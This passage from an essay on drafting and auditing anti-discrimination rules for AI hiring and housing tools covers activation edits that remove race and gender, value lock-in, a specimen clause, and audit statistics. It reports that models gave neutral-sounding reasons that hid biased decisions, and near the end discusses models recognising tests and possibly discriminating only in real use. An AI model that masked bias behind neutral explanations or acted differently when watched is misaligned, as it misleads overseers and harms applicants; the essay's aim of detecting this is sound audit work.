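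Some of the models gave a short explanation before each decision, but these explanations did not reveal the bias. A model would reject one version of a candidate and accept the other, giving a neutral-sounding reason each time. An employer who reviews an agent's written reasons could miss the bias. Such bias may be getting harder to detect, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

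### Changing the model instead of the instruction

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and gender at all. As a model reads a text, it computes long rows of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of these numbers. The researchers used this as follows:

1. They ran the model on invented decisions that differed in the person's race, and averaged the activations for each racial group.
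2. They subtracted one average from the other and adjusted for how much each number normally varies. This gave a direction, *u*, along which the model represents race.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along *u* and took the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model read a real application, they moved its activations to that midpoint.

They did the same for gender. If *v* is the original activation and *u* has length 1, the new activation is

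*v* + (*b* − *v* · *u*) *u*.

For example, if typically white names average 2 along this direction and typically Black names average 6, every application gets a 4, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

This reduced the gaps to under 1 percent in most settings and below 2.5 percent in all of them. The share of candidates the models accepted in unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 percent. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 percent for two of the models and by 1 to 3.7 percent for Gemma-3 models. The directions came from short invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés with long company descriptions, where the instructions had failed.

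The edit for race also helped with a proxy for race. In another experiment, the researchers removed the names and added membership of an alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models treated the two groups differently, and the edit reduced the difference. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region, but because the edit targeted race, its success suggests that race explains much of the effect.

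The edit works like a very strict list. Someone has to name each trait and collect examples that differ in it before computing a direction, so an edit for race and gender gives no protection to an applicant from a Buraku district. The edit also suits anti-classification much better than anti-subordination, because a model that can't detect which applicants are women may still reject people with career gaps.

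The edit would do harm where a trait is relevant. A model that couldn't use information about sex would give worse advice to a pregnant patient, so a developer would have to turn the edit on for ranking applicants and off for most other work. Customers who use a closed model over the internet normally can't access its activations, so they would depend on the developer to do this.

### Values that change with place and time

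A developer can also measure whether its model behaves differently in different countries. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compared the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations and reduced thousands of values to four scales, such as one from emotional warmth to rigour. Such a scale can show that a model is gentler in one language than in another, but it is too general to show how the model treats a particular group. To measure that, the developer needs to run a swap test in the local language, with local names and addresses.

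An AI model that everybody uses may also slow down the social changes it is meant to follow. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) study this with a mathematical model and a simulation. Each person in the mathematical model has a personal AI assistant. *V* stands for the person's values, *M* for the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* for the values that would suit current conditions.

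At each step the assistant updates its picture by λ(*V* − *M*), so a higher λ means that it learns faster. The person learns from experience, which moves *V* towards *E*, but also listens to the assistant, which pulls *V* back towards *M*. Without random variation and the influence of other people, which the full model includes, the person's values change at each step by

α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*),

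where α is the strength of the assistant's influence and *w* is how quickly the person learns.

Suppose that conditions change at a steady speed *s*. These two rules imply that the person's values eventually trail behind by a constant distance of

(*s* / *w*)(1 + α / λ).

If *s* is 0.01 and *w* is 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. With an assistant whose α is 0.2 and whose λ is 0.05, the person trails by 0.5, five times as far. If the assistant learns four times faster, the distance falls to 0.2. If it never updates its picture, the distance grows at every step, because the person's values move at only a third of the speed of change.

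Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in and argue for alignment that adapts over time. In their model, people use an assistant more when it better matches their values, so a person and an assistant can both stay out of date without the person noticing.

A list that nobody amends is like an assistant that never updates its picture of its user. A purpose clause can adapt further, at least if the developer keeps training new models on recent text. But the comparison is loose, because a specification is one text for millions of people, while the equations describe a personal assistant that learns from its user. The numbers above are only illustrations, and nobody has measured α or λ for real people.

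Adapting to changing norms is not always good. A model that adapted to German norms through the 1930s would have learned to exclude Jews. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting some social processes may be a moral necessity. The best argument for a fixed list when norms change is that "religion" stays on it until someone removes it, whereas a purpose clause interpreted in light of current opinion can weaken as opinion gets worse. A drafter who accepts this argument could make entries easy to add and hard to remove.

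### An experiment that would compare the two forms

None of these studies trains two otherwise identical models, one on a list of protected traits and the other on a purpose clause, and then tests both for discrimination in unfamiliar situations. Kundu and colleagues' comparison, which changed only the principles, is a good starting point for such a study.

The two clauses should express the same theory, since otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference came from the form or the theory. For example, a list that forbids considering race, religion and sex could be compared with the relevance principle. Each clause would need a version with explanations and one without, because *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that explanations have a large effect of their own. That makes four models, and a fifth with no clause would show how much any of this training achieves. All the training cases could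 be American chats about race, religion and sex.

The researchers would then test the models on the three changes:

- For a new task, the model would work as an agent that fills a whole vacancy, with a realistic company description and nobody mentioning fairness.
- For a new place, it would rank Japanese applicants whose addresses do or don't suggest a Buraku background.
- For a later date, it would read news from an invented country where people who have recovered from some illness begin to lose their jobs, and then screen applicants there. A real group wouldn't do, because the model may already have read about it.

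Under both theories, it is wrong to reject an accountant because of a Buraku address or a past illness that no longer affects the work, so the researchers could score the answers without choosing between the theories. They would also need cases where a trait is relevant, such as a medical question, to detect a model that ignores every trait.

Detecting small differences would take many applications. Suppose each model selects about half the applicants, and the researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between one model's gap and another's. They would need about 8,700 applications per group for each model. They would need fewer if they submitted the same application with only the trait changed. Running these applications would take little computing. Training takes more, but the researchers would have to repeat it several times for each clause, because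 two models trained on the same text can differ by chance.

The pattern of failures would matter more to someone drafting the rules than the average score. If the model trained on the list did worse with addresses in Osaka but equally well with race in the agent's rankings, the developer could mostly fix the problem by adding entries to the list. If the model also did worse with race, a longer list would not be enough.

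## Drafting a combined rule and testing it

Nobody has run that experiment, so a drafter who needs a rule now can't know which form generalizes better. The obvious hedge is to use both, with a list for the traits everyone can foresee and a purpose-based principle for the rest.

### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, and no company uses it.

> *List.* When you help decide who hears about or gets a job, a home, credit or an education, do not treat anyone better or worse because of race, caste, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or age, alone or in combination.
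>
> *Purpose.* Nobody should lose such an opportunity over something irrelevant to it and hard to escape. Use this purpose to interpret the list and protect similar groups, never to shorten the list.
>
> *Stand-ins.* Do not use another fact as a stand-in for a listed trait. If a requirement may shut out a group, ask what the requirement is for and suggest a less harmful one.
>
> *Exceptions.* You may consider a listed trait to make an adjustment, to apply a legal age limit, or when the role requires it. [You may also help with a lawful, openly adopted scheme for an under-represented group.]
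>
> *Priority.* Exceptions come first, then the list, then the rule on stand-ins, then the purpose.

The rule includes a list because employers, applicants and auditors can check it without predicting how the model reasons. The purpose lets the model protect a group that the drafter forgot, and the ban on shortening the list stops a user from persuading the model to stop protecting a listed group. The rule on stand-ins needs two sentences because some people deliberately use a postcode in place of race, while others exclude a group without meaning to. The exceptions keep the list from forbidding a ramp for a wheelchair user or a synagogue's choice of a Jewish director. More specific rules take priority over more general ones so that a vague sentence never overrides a definite one.

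The clause covers only decisions about four kinds of opportunity, so medical and factual questions need no exception. But it also leaves out some important decisions, such as which patients get a transplant, and the developer would need another rule for those.

The brackets mark the sentence about schemes, which a drafter who accepts anti-classification would delete.

### Four cases

Suppose a business tells the model to show a job ad only to people under 40. Age is on the list, the clause covers who hears about a job, and no exception applies. The model should refuse the age limit and offer to advertise the job without it. Unless the bracketed sentence applies, the clause would also stop a business from showing a job ad only to people over 50, which the American age discrimination statute allows.

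The clause is less clear when nobody mentions age. Chien and colleagues describe a complaint in which the group Real Women in Trucking alleges that Meta's system for delivering job advertisements chose its audience by age and gender. If a business asks the model to show a job advertisement to whoever is most likely to click, and those people are mostly young, the model should suggest a wider audience. But the clause doesn't specify how large a skew is too large.

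A landlord who asks the model to drop every applicant with a housing voucher is a harder case. Under the American voucher programme known as Section 8, low-income tenants typically pay no more than 30 percent of their income in rent, and the government pays the rest. Vouchers aren't on the list, and the rule on stand-ins forbids the request only if the landlord is using vouchers to avoid a listed group. New York City's human rights commission regards such refusals as a proxy for bias against some races or against families with children, according to Brand (2026), in *New York’s highest court upholds key protection for low-income renters*. But the model can't tell whether that is true of this landlord, so it should ask what the landlord's purpose is.

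If the landlord fears unpaid rent, a voucher is a poor reason to reject someone, because the government pays most of the rent. Tenants in Massachusetts made this argument against SafeRent, a company whose screening scores relied on credit history. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores people with vouchers. If the landlord instead objects to the programme's inspections and delays, the objection is real but is about the programme, not the tenant. Someone who accepts anti-subordination would still protect voucher holders, who are poor and have few other options, while someone who accepts anti-classification could reply that a landlord may decline to deal with a government programme. The clause doesn't settle this, because it doesn't define "irrelevant".

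American law doesn't settle it everywhere either. Wiedemer (2025) argues that Congress would have to amend the Fair Housing Act to protect voucher holders. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Appellate Division Confirms State Law Mandating Landlord Participation in Section 8* counts similar protections in at least 19 states and more than 130 municipalities, and PRRAC estimates that such laws cover over 57 percent of voucher holders. In those places, a separate rule against helping people break the law would decide the case.

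Suppose a charity asks the model to shortlist applicants for a scholarship open only to first-generation students, meaning those whose parents have no university degree. The model should help, although the purpose might seem to protect the children of graduates, who lose an opportunity over something they can't change. Parents' education isn't on the list, and it is relevant to the scholarship's aim of supporting people who have nobody at home to explain how university works. The answer is less clear if the charity also chose this criterion to bring in more Black students, and tells the model so. The rule on stand-ins then seems to forbid the scheme, unless the drafter kept the bracketed sentence and the charity is open about its aim. Mixed motives like these are probably common, and the clause has no rule for them.

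Finally, a dating app asks the model to build a filter that lets users hide people of chosen ethnicities. The clause allows the filter because dating isn't one of the four opportunities, and the purpose extends the list to new groups but not to new settings. That is defensible for an individual's choice, for much the same privacy reasons the Ninth Circuit gave about roommates. It is harder to defend for a company with millions of users, because people of some ethnicities could disappear from most searches. Grindr removed its ethnicity filter in 2020, while some other companies kept theirs and argued that minority users use them to find each other. A drafter who objects to such filters would have to add dating to the clause and then decide whether users may still state a preference.

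### A test for each part

| Part of the clause | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List | Swap tests | Harm through proxies |
| Stand-ins | Selection-rate ratios | The reason for a gap |
| Purpose and exceptions | Hard cases that experts have labelled | Mistakes that the experts share |
| All of them | Agreement between repeated runs | Mistakes that the model makes every time |

The auditor should run a swap test for each trait in each of the four settings, because results in one don't predict results in another. *VIBE* (2026) tested twelve speech models for bias by accent and gender. On its scale, the average gap was about 2 when the models reviewed job candidates and about 14 when they gave advice. The job applications should also include realistic details about the employer, like those that exposed hidden gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

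The test should include close decisions. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), eleven models rated the urgency of fifteen emergency scenarios in which the researchers varied people's religious appearance, gender or race. The models showed almost no bias in the six scenarios that described violence in progress, and nearly all of it appeared in the other nine. A hiring test with only obviously excellent and obviously unqualified applicants would probably miss bias in the same way.

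A model can also pass because it can't tell good candidates from bad ones and so treats every group alike. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality." The auditor should therefore include applicants of different quality and check that the better ones get higher scores.

Swap tests that change only names miss proxies such as languages and hobbies, which *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found in anonymised résumés. Selection-rate ratios can reveal the resulting harm if the auditor has a realistic pool of applicants. The 0.8 threshold for these ratios is only a rule of thumb, and Chien and colleagues note that American courts generally want a gap to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter. With a million applicants per group, a gap between selection rates of 50 and 49.8 percent would be statistically significant but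 too small to matter.

To test the purpose and the exceptions, the developer needs hard cases with agreed answers. It could write 500 requests like the four above and have at least five experts, including supporters of both theories, label them independently. The experts should record what the clause requires, even if they would have preferred a different clause. Some cases should call for treating groups differently, as the difference-awareness benchmarks do, so that a model can't score well by ignoring every trait. The developer should score the model only on cases where most experts agree, and use the others to decide how to amend the clause. It should also keep some cases out of training.

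If 300 cases remain after that and the model gets 80 percent right, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good clause from a bad one, but not to choose between two similar wordings.

The last test is to run each case about 20 times. A model that decided each application by coin toss would pass the swap tests and the selection-rate test, but repeated runs would reveal the randomness. If a model approves an application with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 82 percent when *p* is 0.9 and 50 percent for a coin toss. The auditor should also vary the wording slightly, because a model set to give its most likely answer may repeat itself exactly until the wording changes.

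*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment screening, found that JEV, which it classes as a "decision model", was more consistent between runs than leading generative models. JEV still had small biases, particularly when names signalled the group. The researchers tested 572 edited English CVs, and they caution that their results don't measure effects on real applicants or certify any model as fair.

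### How many cases a test needs

The auditor should decide in advance which gap is large enough to matter, because smaller gaps need far more cases. To compare two groups with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, she needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

applicants in each group. The number 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², which gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap (its power). For rates of 50 and 45 percent, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

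A swap test needs fewer cases because both versions of an application have the same qualifications. The last column assumes that the model's answer changes in 10 percent of pairs.

| Selection rates | Separate applicants, per group | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 | 310 |
| 50% and 48% | 9,800 | 1,960 |

These must be different cases. Running 78 résumés 20 times each produces 1,560 answers, but the answers for one résumé tend to resemble each other. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by averaging the repeated results for each person or organisation before testing for a difference.

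A test with too few cases can make a biased model look fair. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), language models answered surveys as imaginary people, and the researchers varied traits such as education and gender. With 100 cases per comparison, they could reliably detect a difference of 0.28 standard deviations. The effect of education was 0.59, but the effect of gender was 0.12, too small for the test to detect reliably. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends reporting a null result as underpowered if the sample was too small to detect the effect.

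Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor runs ten independent tests of a fair model at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Testing each of the specimen clause's seven traits in each of its four settings would take 28 such tests and raise the chance to about 76 percent.

The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 comparisons of how well models answered exam questions in different personas. Five were significant before this correction and two after it. But with the correction for 28 tests, the auditor would need about 3,130 applicants per group to detect the gap between 50 and 45 percent, twice as many as without it.

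The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses, is less strict. For each test, the auditor calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the model were fair. She sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most 0.05 × *k* / *m*, and reports the first *k* results. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps to about 5 percent.

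She can also check every finding on fresh cases. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) shuffled a model's errors so that any pattern in them would be false. In one setting, requiring confirmation on held-out cases cut the chance of reporting a pattern from 9.8 to 3.7 percent. For a developer choosing which gaps to fix, combining this procedure with fresh cases is probably best, because a missed bias harms applicants, while a false alarm mostly means running another test.

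### Tests that misled

A large test can still measure the wrong thing. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) presents four case studies in which a reasonable-looking test would have led a company to the wrong conclusion.

In the first, a company wants a model to summarise résumés for a hiring manager. The researchers had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for social workers and made four copies of each, with typically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. Five small models summarised them, and the researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of how closely a text matches a reference text. Each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 across the groups. Llama-2-7B had the highest average, so a company might well have chosen it.

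Another model then acted as the hiring manager and decided from the summaries whom to interview. With Llama-2's summaries, the gap in interview rates between the best-off and worst-off groups was 5.2 percentage points, and white candidates did better than Black and Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the gap was under 2 points. When Llama-2 wrote its summaries without seeing names and the researchers added the names afterwards, the gap fell from 5.2 to 2 points, which suggests that most of the bias came from the summaries.

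One pair of summaries by a third model shows how this can happen. The model wrote 1,009 characters about "John Harris" and described him as compassionate. For the same résumé under the name "Diego Hernandez", it wrote 733 characters and left that word out. Hernandez's summary had the better ROUGE score, but only Harris got an interview. Zollo and colleagues found that differences in tone, length and words suggesting empathy or reliability were a better guide to the interview gap than ROUGE.

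The size of the gap is uncertain. With 250 résumés per group, 5.2 points is 13 interviews and 2 points is 5, so chance could explain part of the difference. The hiring manager was also a model. But whatever the exact numbers, equal scores for the quality of a text don't guarantee equal decisions by whoever reads it.

The second case study concerns red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Seven models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions, and the researchers put them to four chatbots with "women" as the target. Llama-3-8B seemed the worst of the four when the researchers looked at all seven sets, but the best on the questions Mistral-7B wrote. A developer that used only one source could therefore pick the worst chatbot by accident, or choose the source that makes its own model look good.

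In the third, Gemma-2-2B gave more toxic answers than the larger Gemma-2-9B to single hostile questions about gay people, but the larger model did worse when the same questions came after a few exchanges about mathematics or health. The fourth tested an image generator at different values of a setting that users can change. At a low value, pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women got similar scores for sexual content, but at higher values the scores for Latina women rose far above the rest.

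The models are old and were small even for their time, so these results don't show how current models behave, but they suggest some changes to the test plan. If the model writes summaries, the auditor should measure the decisions people make after reading them. She should also draw hostile questions from several sources, put some test cases late in long conversations, and vary the settings that customers can change.

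### When nobody recorded the group

Calculating a selection-rate ratio requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and that information is often missing. When Allstate settled a case about insurance prices and race in 2007, it could not notify the people affected because it had no record of its customers' race. American mortgage lenders, by contrast, have to report data on their applicants, and people suing Navy Federal Credit Union have used research based on those data.

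Investigators can estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black are 2 to 3. If a Black person is six times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 12 to 3, or an 80 percent chance. Meta agreed to use a version of this method to check its housing advertisements.

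The estimates can hide a gap. Suppose an employer selects 60 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are the same size and the method assigns a random 20 percent of each group to the other, the measured rates are 57 and 48 percent. That ratio is 0.84, so the employer seems to pass the 0.8 test. Errors that aren't random can also exaggerate a gap, for example if most of the people the method mislabels are from poor neighbourhoods.

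Surnames and addresses also reveal little about disability or sexual orientation. It is better for employers to invite applicants to state their group, without showing the answers to the model that ranks them. Some people will decline, so the auditor should check whether their selection rate differs from everyone else's. If she can't get group data, she can still run swap tests, but she shouldn't report them as evidence of equal outcomes.

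### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested might discriminate only in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and the rest from ordinary use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

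This measures an ability that models may not act on. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models hardly changed their behaviour when they wrote that they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns discrimination.

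Swap tests may be easy for a model to recognise, because researchers have used stereotypical names on otherwise identical résumés for more than twenty years. An auditor can make them harder to spot by taking real applications, with permission, and changing one detail in each. She should also compare selection rates in the tests with those in actual use. If the model favours no group in the tests but favours one among similar real applicants, she should trust the real decisions.

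Developers can also look inside the model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found that gender, race and social class affected how several open models internally represented a user's expertise, even where tests of behaviour showed no gap. Changing these representations changed the models' answers. This gives the auditor a reason to test the models on more tasks, though it doesn't prove that they would discriminate in use.

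### Amending the rule

The voucher case shows that somebody has to decide what the clause means after the developer publishes it. The developer should have the final say, because it trains the model and is responsible for what the model does. But it should first consult a standing panel that includes discrimination lawyers from several countries, supporters of both theories, employers and landlords, and people from the groups affected. The panel should publish its advice so that outsiders can see when the developer rejects it.

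Public votes are a less reliable method. In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, members of the public submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. He and colleagues note that the proposals included accepting people of all races and religions, but also not training AI on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The organisers filtered out many conflicts, but some remained. He and colleagues add that such exercises need a better way to distinguish bad-faith proposals from sincere but unpopular minority views. This matters particularly for a discrimination rule, because the groups that most need protection may be small or disliked. The public can still be very useful for suggesting groups and cases that the panel has missed.

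Four kinds of evidence should prompt a review: complaints, a swap test that shows a gap for an unlisted group, a change in the law, and hard cases on which the experts disagree. To add a group, the panel could apply the four questions for unlisted groups and require evidence that the model or its users treat the group worse. Removing a group should require much stronger evidence, such as two reviews a year apart that both find the protection unnecessary.

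He and colleagues observe that government agencies turn vague statutes into detailed guidance, while methods for training models on principles have no comparable safeguard. A developer could create a simple version by publishing a short record of each decision. For the voucher case, it might read:

> *Housing vouchers, December 2026.* Do not help a landlord reject applicants because they have a voucher. A voucher does not show that someone will be a bad tenant. You may explain the programme's inspections and delays. Two of nine panel members disagreed because they thought landlords should be free to avoid a government programme. Review this decision if new evidence shows that the programme's costs fall heavily on small landlords.

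The dissent and the reason for review are worth including so that the next panel can see what would justify a change. The date matters because law can change quickly. 6sqft's *New York law banning discrimination against Section 8 tenants struck down* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an appeals court struck down New York State's ban on refusing vouchers, ruling that it forced landlords to accept warrantless inspections. On 23 November the state's highest court reversed that ruling. A landlord in Ithaca who consulted a model trained on text from that summer would probably read that refusing vouchers was legal.

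The developer should use each decision in training and add it to the test cases. After every amendment, it should rerun all the earlier cases, because a new sentence about vouchers could also change how the model treats applicants for the scholarship.
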